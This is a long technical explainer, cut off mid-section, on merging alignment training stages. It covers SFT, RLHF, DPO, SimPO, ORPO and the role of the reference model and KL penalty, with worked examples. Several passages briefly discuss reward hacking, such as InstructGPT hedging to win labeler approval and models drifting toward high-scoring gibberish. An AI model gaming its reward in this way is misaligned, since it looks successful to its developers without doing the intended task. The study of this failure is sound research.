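# Merging the Stages of Alignment Training: What Is Gained and What Is Lost

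## What are the stages of alignment training, and what does merging them mean?

Alignment training turns a language model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers usually do alignment training in stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the probability of example answers, and then train it on judgements about which of several answers is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes current practice as a many-stage process that also includes further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

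"Merging" can mean several changes to this sequence. A developer can train on example answers and preferences in a single run, which removes the separate SFT stage. A developer can also keep the stages but drop the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that developers use to measure how far the model drifts during later training. This copy is usually the SFT checkpoint, the weights saved at the end of SFT. The two changes are easy to confuse because some methods make both, but each is possible without the other.

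### One prompt through the classic pipeline

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that became the default model in the company's commercial service in January 2022. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated the need for it with a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, he said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Fortune (2022) described another likely failure on the same prompt, writing more phrases like the request. Both responses make sense for a system that predicts how a web page would continue. InstructGPT answered that "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and that they sent the pictures home for everyone to see.

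If the Moon prompt had been in the training data, it would have gone through the three steps described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

First, one of about 40 contractors writes a good answer for a six-year-old. The team gathered such demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The model learns by imitation, as training raises the probability of the token the contractor used at each position in the answer. The resulting SFT model tends to answer the question, whereas GPT-3 would have continued the page.

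In the second step, the SFT model writes four to nine answers to the Moon prompt, and a contractor ranks them. The ranking is then split into preference pairs, each consisting of the prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Four ranked answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from fairly noisy data on a small group's preferences.

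The third step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model answers the Moon prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm) then adjusts the model's weights to favor answers that score higher. The team also subtracted a penalty from the reward at every token for moving away from the SFT model. Reinforcement learning against this kind of reward model is called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

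The stages were never completely separate. SFT models supplied most of the answers that contractors ranked. The SFT model was also the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model for the penalty, and the reward model began as an SFT model without its last layer. A later stage also affected an earlier one, since the team chose its final SFT model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. Removing a stage therefore also removes what it contributes to the others.

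### Preferences, drift and forgetting

To learn from rankings, the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one and r the score. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one account of the Moon landing scores one point higher than another, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, they will prefer it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labelers' choices. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, which matters for DPO.

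The penalty in the third step uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take the answers that the model now writes. For each, divide the probability that the model gives it by the probability that the reference model gives it, and take the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the model has become four times as likely as the reference to write each of its typical answers, it is about 1.4. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the whole objective as

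$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They give two reasons for the second term. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, so a model that strays far from them can collect high scores that mean little. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

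Straying in that way can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. InstructGPT may show a mild case. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told labelers to reward humility, so labelers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference from them.

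Forgetting is the loss, during a later stage, of behaviour learned in an earlier one. After PPO, InstructGPT did worse than plain GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI's researchers called this an "alignment tax". A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward and never fully restored two of the test scores. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the PPO updates worked better, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

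Forgetting can also happen between two rounds of preference training, and is often partial. In one experiment from *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model trained first on harmlessness pairs and then on helpfulness pairs. Its harmlessness margin, the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers, fell from 0.925 to 0.707. The model still ranked harmlessness pairs correctly more often than a neutral baseline would.

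Another distinction that recurs in the evidence is who wrote the training answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy learning as learning from answers that the current model has just sampled, and off-policy learning as learning from answers from any other source. The contractor's Moon answer is off-policy data, while the answers that PPO scores are on-policy. Preference pairs written by the SFT model are close to on-policy when preference training begins, but become less so with every update. The related terms "offline" and "online" describe whether training uses a fixed dataset or keeps collecting new interactions.

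### Four ways of merging

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, combines the second and third steps of the InstructGPT pipeline into one. It expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities relative to those of a reference model, so the language model can be trained directly on preference pairs with one loss. SFT is still a separate step. If the SFT model behind a public set of preference pairs is unavailable, the developer makes a substitute reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The paper calls DPO a "single stage policy learning approach", which is accurate in that there is no separate reward-model stage, but misleading because SFT still comes first. In the stricter sense, a single-stage method starts from the base model and does SFT and preference training together.

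Reference-free losses remove the reference model, a frozen copy used for comparison. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) scores an answer by the average log-probability per token that the model in training gives it. The method still starts from an SFT model. In the experiments that started from base models, Meng, Xia and Chen fine-tuned on a dataset of conversations before training on preference pairs.

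**Dropping the separate SFT stage.** *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) trains the base model on the ordinary SFT loss for the chosen answer plus a penalty on the rejected one, with no reference model. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a single run, but minimises λ times the DPO loss plus (1 − λ) times the SFT loss. A larger λ puts more weight on preferences. This method keeps DPO's reference model, and its SFT examples and preference pairs can come from different datasets, whereas ORPO takes its example answers from the pairs themselves.

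| Method | Separate SFT stage? | Reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes |
| SimPO | Yes | No |
| ORPO | No | No |
| Joint SFT and DPO | No | Yes |

The table lists what each method requires, but a developer can add more. Meng and colleagues, for example, started ORPO from an SFT checkpoint in their comparisons and found that it did better than from a base model. The "No" for joint training also needs a qualification, because a joint loss can remove the SFT stage from the main run and still depend on a separate SFT checkpoint for its reference model. When Fernando and colleagues ran DPO and then SFT as a baseline, they got the reference model by first fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

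**Mixing goals within reinforcement learning.** The remaining kind of merging concerns what a reinforcement learning run optimises, so it does not fit the table. InstructGPT, which mixed pretraining updates into PPO, was an early and modest example. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually apply SFT and reinforcement learning in sequence, but it also lists a growing family of hybrids. SRFT optimises imitation and reward together in one stage. ReLIFT interleaves reinforcement learning with SFT on the hardest questions. Another method switches between the two depending on the model's current performance. Runs that combine several rewards extend the same idea.

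### What merging promises and what it might cost

The most concrete benefit promised by merging is lower memory use. DPO holds two copies of the model during training and runs both the chosen and the rejected answer through each, for four forward passes per batch. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs one copy and two passes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference copy saves 70 to 140 gigabytes, roughly the size of the weights at one or two bytes each.

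Halving the number of models saves less than half the run time and memory, partly because the frozen reference model needs none of the extra memory that training requires. On eight H100 processors with an 8-billion-parameter model, SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model's passes separately, which is not standard practice, so the memory advantage depends partly on how DPO is implemented.

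Fewer stages should also mean fewer runs to tune, but the saving in computation looks minor, at least on InstructGPT's figures. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for one day). The reinforcement learning model took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the whole procedure at under 2% of pretraining's compute and data. Skipping SFT mostly saves a developer the work of choosing settings for another run and checking its result. A merged run can even take longer. In the experiments of Fernando and colleagues, computing both losses at every step raised run time by over 50%, although alternating between them added almost nothing.

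Less forgetting is the most interesting promised benefit of merging and the hardest to assess. Fernando and colleagues argue that a model inevitably loses some of what it learned in the first stage during the second, and that a KL penalty cannot prevent this when the data change between stages. They prove that on some datasets, sequential training never reaches the best compromise between the two losses, however long it runs, but they don't estimate how common this is. The proof also covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order.

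*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns, however, that a model trained without a reference model has more freedom to collapse or drift, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training. The SimPO paper acknowledges that the method could in principle lead to reward hacking, with a low loss but degenerate output, though it reports no such collapse with proper tuning. This concern does not apply to joint SFT and DPO training, which keeps the reference model.

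A second worry is that merging the stages gives developers less control. With separate stages, a developer can finish SFT, look at the result, and then choose the preference data and the strength of the penalty. A merged loss fixes the balance through λ while both kinds of learning are under way. Fernando and colleagues claim instead that merging improves control. In their tests on a one-billion-parameter model, changing λ produced an even spread of compromises between the two objectives, while DPO followed by SFT leaned towards SFT even when DPO got five times as much training.

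The last possible loss is the intermediate checkpoint. A developer who trains in one run has no SFT model to return to if the preference data turn out to be bad. The developer also can't sample new answers from that model for labelers to rank, or use it as a baseline for the final model. The InstructGPT team used its largest SFT model as the baseline in its human evaluations, so it could tell how much reinforcement learning had added to imitation.

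## What does the reference model do?

The reference model enters RLHF through the KL penalty. The objective is the model's expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. This objective has an exact solution, which shows how the reference and β together limit how far the model moves from the reference. DPO's loss follows from that solution in a few more steps.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

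Take a single prompt x. With the KL divergence written out, the objective is the average, over answers y that the model itself writes, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues find the best model as follows. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then puts everything inside one logarithm, so the task is to minimise the average of

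$$\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one across all answers. Call their sum Z(x):

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

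and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference and the reward, but not on the model in training. Training can therefore reduce only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum.

The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimum as a tilt of the reference towards high reward, which fades as β grows. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward.

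### The reference as a prior

The same formula appears in statistics as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior beliefs by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior, meaning the updated beliefs. β sets how much the evidence counts. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the factor exp(r) to the fourth power, which is the same as counting the evidence four times.

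The KL penalty also preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues argue that without it, the optimum would collapse onto the highest-scoring answer even if the reward were perfect. A model that gave everyone the single best account of the Moon landing, word for word, would have lost the original model's variety and any sense of how uncertain its answers are. They add that reinforcement learning without a KL term tends to degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that minimising the divergence, rather than maximising the reward, explains RLHF's success.

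That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics requires. The equivalence is exact, but it concerns an ideal optimum that a real network may be unable to represent or that training may never reach. Korbak and colleagues treat this as an advantage because it separates choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β, and that it doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

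### A worked example

Suppose that a model can give only three answers to the request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. One is good, one is mediocre and one is gibberish. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. A faulty reward model scores them 1, 0 and 4, so it likes the gibberish best. The formula gives these results:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 | Optimum at β = 1 with a uniform reference |
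|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 1 | 78.2% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Mediocre | 0.399 | 0 | 19.1% | under 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Gibberish | 0.001 | 4 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 93.6% |

The reference model makes the good answer 600 times as likely as the gibberish. The gibberish's reward is three points higher, which at β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to the good answer by about 20, so the good answer is still more likely. At β = 0.25 the same difference multiplies the odds by about 163,000, and the gibberish becomes more likely. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.47.

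The last column keeps β at 1 but replaces the reference with one that gives all three answers the same probability. The penalty is as strong as before, but the gibberish wins easily because a uniform reference contains no information about which answers make sense. The anchor therefore needs both a sensible reference and a large enough β.

If β is too large, the model learns almost nothing. At β = 10, the gibberish stays at about 0.1%, but the good answer rises only from 60% to about 62%. The anchor also can't correct a wrong reward. Even at β = 1, where the result looks healthy, the gibberish is 26 times as likely as under the reference.

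### From the optimum to the DPO loss

To use the formula directly, a developer would need Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. RLHF gets around this by approaching the optimum through reinforcement learning. DPO instead runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

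So if a model is optimal for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. When the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt, that term is in both rewards and cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[s^*(y_w) - s^*(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } s^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The last step is to put the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π\* and to maximise the probability of the choices that people actually made. For each preference pair, the loss is

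$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

We can check this with the worked example, where at β = 1 the good answer's probability rose from 0.6 to 0.782 and the mediocre one's fell from 0.399 to 0.191. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is about 0.27 for the good answer and −0.73 for the mediocre one. These differ by 1, which is the difference between the two rewards.

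The loss no longer has a separate KL penalty, and the reference now acts through the gradient. Each pair raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to one minus the probability inside the logarithm. When the model and the reference are identical, the weight is 0.5 for every pair. As the model separates the two answers more widely than the reference does, the weight falls toward zero. If the log-odds between the two answers have grown by 20 since the start, the weight is 0.12 at β = 0.1 but still 0.45 at β = 0.01. A small β therefore lets DPO separate the answers much further before the updates shrink. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

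### Where DPO's anchor does not reach

The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities match the optimum for every possible answer, but the training loss includes only probability ratios for answers in the dataset.

Suppose the dataset compares the good answer with the mediocre one many times and never includes the gibberish. The optimum at β = 1 makes the good answer about four times as likely as the mediocre one. A model that gives the gibberish 90%, the good answer 8% and the mediocre one 2% has the same ratio between the good and mediocre answers, so its DPO loss is the same. But its KL divergence from the reference is about 5.9, compared with 0.15 for the optimum. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that, even with unlimited data, DPO determines the model's probabilities only up to a constant factor on the answers the data cover.

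*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to establish a formal separation between DPO and RLHF. Its counterexample also has three answers, and the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. A model can fit the reward almost perfectly on the first two and still give the third some probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. RLHF avoids this because it measures the KL divergence on the model's own samples, so the penalty applies if the model starts to write the third answer. The paper proves that when the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF optimum has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference.

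Both examples treat each answer's probability as if it could be adjusted independently. In a neural network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so training on some of them changes the others' probabilities too. Song and colleagues give a case in which this helps, because DPO raises the probability of the best answer even though that answer isn't in the dataset. So the theory shows that DPO allows unpenalised drift, but not how much drift occurs in practice.

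Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the dataset and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the model in training. These samples need no labels or reward model. In summarising Reddit posts, with three runs per setting, a 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a KL divergence from its reference of 44.9 with DPO and 27.1 with HyPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 69.0 and 49.0. HyPO also had higher win rates as judged by GPT-4, at 46.4% compared with DPO's 42.2% for the smaller model and 50.5% compared with 44.4% for the larger. HyPO again kept the model closer to its reference when training lasted five epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. Its win rates were still below PPO's, and sampling during training makes it less simple than DPO.

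A KL penalty on the model's own samples also has a weakness, because it limits the average drift but not the drift of each answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which also combines offline pairs with regularisation on unlabelled samples, notes that limiting the KL divergence does not limit the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a given answer. The gibberish at β = 1 is a small example, since its probability rose 26-fold while the total divergence was 0.15.

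### Choosing β and the reference

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) report the most direct test of the reference model's role in DPO. They started from two public SFT models with seven billion parameters each, one built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 preference pairs with scores from GPT-4. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own, and used the length-controlled score, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

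| β | Mistral SFT model | Tulu 2 SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best β was well below the 0.1 that the developers of both model families had used for DPO, but lowering it another step or two hurt performance substantially. A small β helps partly because a large one keeps the model too close to the reference for DPO to reverse the reference's mistakes. The Mistral SFT model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of validation pairs. DPO at β = 0.1 raised this to 49.5%, and at β = 0.01 to 60.5%.

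The damage seems to begin with single tokens. With a weaker anchor, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed enormously, some by a factor of around 22,000. Among common tokens, the marker that ends an answer lost the most probability, which fits the longer answers Liu and colleagues saw at low β. DPO's anchor applies to whole answers, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to a few tokens inside them.

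Liu and colleagues also removed the reference from the DPO loss and changed nothing else. They prove that the resulting loss matches an objective of expected reward plus β times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. Up to a constant, the entropy term is a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, as in the last column of the worked example. With the best β for each, the Mistral model scored 12.84 without the reference and 16.25 with it. Its answers averaged 745 tokens without the reference and 359 with it.

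This is a cleaner test than most comparisons between DPO and reference-free methods, because those methods replace the reference with something else. ORPO, for instance, had beaten a DPO model trained at β = 0.1, but in a comparable setting it scored 14.7, below DPO at β = 0.01. ORPO also drops the SFT stage, so that result can't isolate the effect of the reference.

A stronger reference model improved results in some pairings but not others. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger models as references, an instruction-tuned Mistral that scored 20.55 on its own and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 34.40. The Mistral SFT model rose to 20.25 with the instruction-tuned Mistral as its reference, but reached only 15.37 with Llama 3, less than with its own SFT checkpoint. Tulu 2 showed the opposite pattern, rising slightly from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama 3 but falling to 7.85 with Mistral.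 Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be compatible with the model in training, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data, but results from two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule.

The best β with a compatible stronger reference was 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value with the SFT checkpoint. By the formula for the optimum, a large β makes the target only slightly different from the reference. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating a better model, which would also explain why the Mistral result was so close to its reference's score.

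*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gets a stronger reference without an outside model. It trains the SFT model once with DPO or SimPO and keeps the result as the reference, then trains the original SFT model with DPO on the same pairs. Because the reference now differs from the starting model, the pairs no longer all begin with a weight of 0.5. Pairs that the first run learned to separate get more weight, and pairs that it failed on get less.

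Across four models with three or seven billion parameters, the second run raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average. Because Pre-DPO trains twice, Pan and colleagues also compared it with two epochs of ordinary DPO. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, one epoch of DPO scored 36.3, two epochs scored 35.2 and Pre-DPO scored 39.3, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. When they split the pairs in half, the new reference worked better on the half it was trained on, though running all of Pre-DPO on one of the halves beat ordinary DPO by only 0.2 points. Pre-DPO also generally needed a larger β than DPO.

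### Moving the reference during training

Pan and colleagues change the reference between runs, but a developer can also change it during a run. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways to do this. A soft update blends a fraction of the current model's parameters into the reference at every step. A hard update copies the current model into the reference after a fixed number of steps. This resets every pair's weight to 0.5, so pairs that had stopped influencing training influence it again.

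Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO, scored 18.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Soft updates raised this to 27.3 and hard updates to 27.7. These gains are large, but the team took the baseline scores from the SimPO paper, whose set-up it copied, instead of running the baselines again. The gains were only two to three points when training started from the instruction-tuned version of the model.

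The team's comparisons on smaller open models gave more mixed results. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred hard updates to ordinary DPO by 49.4% to 41.0%, with the rest tied, but preferred ordinary DPO to soft updates by 47.8% to 40.0%. At 12 billion parameters, both kinds of update narrowly lost to ordinary DPO on the summaries but beat it on a dialogue task.

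Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with fixed and moving references at several values of β. They measured its KL divergence from the original SFT model and had GPT-4 rate its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The two kinds of reference did equally well when the trained model stayed close to the SFT model, but quality fell sooner with the fixed reference as the divergence grew. Distance from the SFT model was therefore not harmful in itself, and lowering β did not have the same effect as moving the reference.

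That is a little surprising, because in theory the two should give the same result. If training reaches the optimum in each round, the first round multiplies the reference by exp(r/β), and a second round that starts from the result multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. Two rounds at β are then equivalent to one at β/2. In Bayesian terms, each reset counts the same evidence again. Four rounds at β = 1 would produce the β = 0.25 column of the worked example, with 99.6% gibberish.

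*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this equivalence in RLHF. One set of runs reset the reference after each round, while another kept the original reference and divided β by the number of the round. Lowering β in steps beat a fixed β, but resetting the reference beat both. According to the paper, a fresh reference keeps the model close to the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty towards an old reference lets it move away. So two procedures with the same optimum can produce different models, at least when training stops short of that optimum.

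Researchers have since used resets for a more practical reason, to keep long reinforcement learning runs from stalling. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarted the optimizer. *FABSVer* (2026) reports the same kind of stall in training on mathematical reasoning, where reward rose slowly late in training while the KL divergence hardly grew. It also copies the current model into the reference, which resets the penalty to zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model's weights as the reference, much like a soft update.

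A moving reference still limits how fast a model changes, but not how far it ends up from the SFT model. After enough resets, the loss no longer ties the model to the behaviour that SFT taught. A moving reference may therefore suit a developer who wants stability, but it is less useful for protecting earlier behaviour.

### What limits drift when the reference is gone

Even without a reference model, several things limit how far a model moves during training. One is the starting checkpoint. Training changes the model in small steps, so a short run from an SFT model will usually end near that model even if the loss has no term that keeps it there.

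A low learning rate and few epochs keep the run short in this sense. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives the standard approximation that links the size of a weight change to drift:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

Here δ is the change in the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each direction. Halving a small change cuts the drift to about a quarter. But a low learning rate limits δ regardless of F, so a small step in a sensitive direction can still change the answers a lot. Developers already rely on low learning rates and short training. In the main Pre-DPO experiments, each round of preference training lasted one epoch, and the best learning rates were between 0.0000005 and 0.000001, at most half the SFT rate.

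Stopping training early may do much of what the KL penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance from its starting point. Measuring that distance still requires a copy of the starting model, but only for occasional checks.

An SFT term ties the model to example answers rather than to another model's probabilities. It keeps raising the probability of the chosen answers and penalizes the model for moving probability elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that several reference-free methods, including ORPO, depend on such a term, while SimPO relies on averaging over tokens.

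Some of these limits on drift are lost when a developer also removes the SFT stage. Staying close to the starting model is useful when a reference-free run begins from an SFT checkpoint, because that model already answers questions. If the run begins from the base model, staying close means continuing to predict web text, so the SFT term has to teach the model to be an assistant and keep it from drifting at the same time.

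## How do single-stage and reference-free methods work?

An SFT term can teach a base model to answer questions, but it teaches the model little about which of two answers is better. Hong and colleagues saw this in the pilot experiment that led them to ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of dialogue preferences. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers became more likely than the chosen ones.

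The SFT loss is a cross-entropy. At each position, it equals the negative log of the probability the model gives to the example's token. The other tokens affect the loss only because all the probabilities must sum to one. Raising the probability of the example's token lowers the total probability of the others, but the loss doesn't depend on which of them become less likely.

Given the earlier request to explain the Moon landing, a base model puts most of its probability on ways a web page might continue, and very little on any direct reply. Fine-tuning on a good reply makes plain, direct replies more likely in general. A mediocre reply shares most of that style and vocabulary, so it also becomes more likely, while the web-page continuations become less likely.

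Hong and colleagues consider this shift towards dialogue the useful part of SFT, and wanted to keep it while mildly penalising the rejected answer. Earlier researchers had penalised particular unwanted tokens, such as repeated words, but that requires a list of those tokens. ORPO uses the rejected answer instead of a list.

### ORPO's loss and gradient

ORPO scores an answer of m tokens by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

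$$P(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), and the odds ratio (OR) divides the chosen answer's odds by the rejected one's. The loss adds a preference term to the SFT loss, with λ as the weight on the preference term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \mathrm{OR}\big)$$

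Suppose P is 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.3 for the rejected one. The SFT loss is −log 0.4, or 0.916. The odds are 0.667 and 0.429, so the odds ratio is 1.56 and the preference loss is 0.496. At λ = 0.1, the setting Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models, the total loss is 0.966, and only about 5% of it comes from the preference term.

The gradient shows what each term does to the model. For the preference term, before multiplying by λ, it is −δh (the paper's printed formula drops the minus sign), where

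$$\delta = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}, \qquad h = \frac{\nabla \log P(y_w\mid x)}{1-P(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\nabla \log P(y_l\mid x)}{1-P(y_l\mid x)}$$

The first factor, δ, sets the size of the update. It is near one when the rejected answer is much more likely under the model, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer becomes the more likely one, much like the weight in DPO. The second factor, h, sets the direction, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one.

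The denominators in h amplify the gradient more when an answer's probability is high, since 1/(1 − P) is about 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9. The penalty is therefore strongest on rejected answers the model is already likely to write. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that the denominators amplify the gradient when the probability is low.

In the example, δ is 0.39. At λ = 0.1, the preference term raises the chosen answer with a weight of 0.065 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.056. The SFT term raises the chosen answer with a weight of 1, so the total upward push is about 19 times the downward one. The SFT term also replaces the anchor in ORPO, since no other part of the loss holds the model to any fixed behaviour.

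Training curves are consistent with this arithmetic. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B at λ = 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely, but the rejected answers did not become less likely. At λ = 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. At λ = 1, both became less likely, and the rejected answers fell faster. A fall in the chosen answer's probability during preference training is called likelihood displacement, and here it happened despite the SFT term. With OPT-350M at λ = 1, only the rejected answers became less likely, so the right λ depends on the model.

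Using odds instead of probabilities makes the penalty milder once the model is confident. Suppose the chosen answer has P = 0.8. To bring the preference loss down to 0.1, the rejected answer's P has to fall to about 0.30 with the odds ratio, but to about 0.08 with the probability ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that such a severe penalty would do damage while the model is still learning to hold a conversation. When they trained with each ratio under the same settings, the probability ratio quickly pushed the rejected answers' average log-probability below −4, or under 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. For answers with low probabilities, the two ratios are almost the same, because the odds are close to the probability.

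### ASFT as an upper bound on ORPO

ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) is a second single-stage method built on odds. It treats the two answers separately and never compares them:

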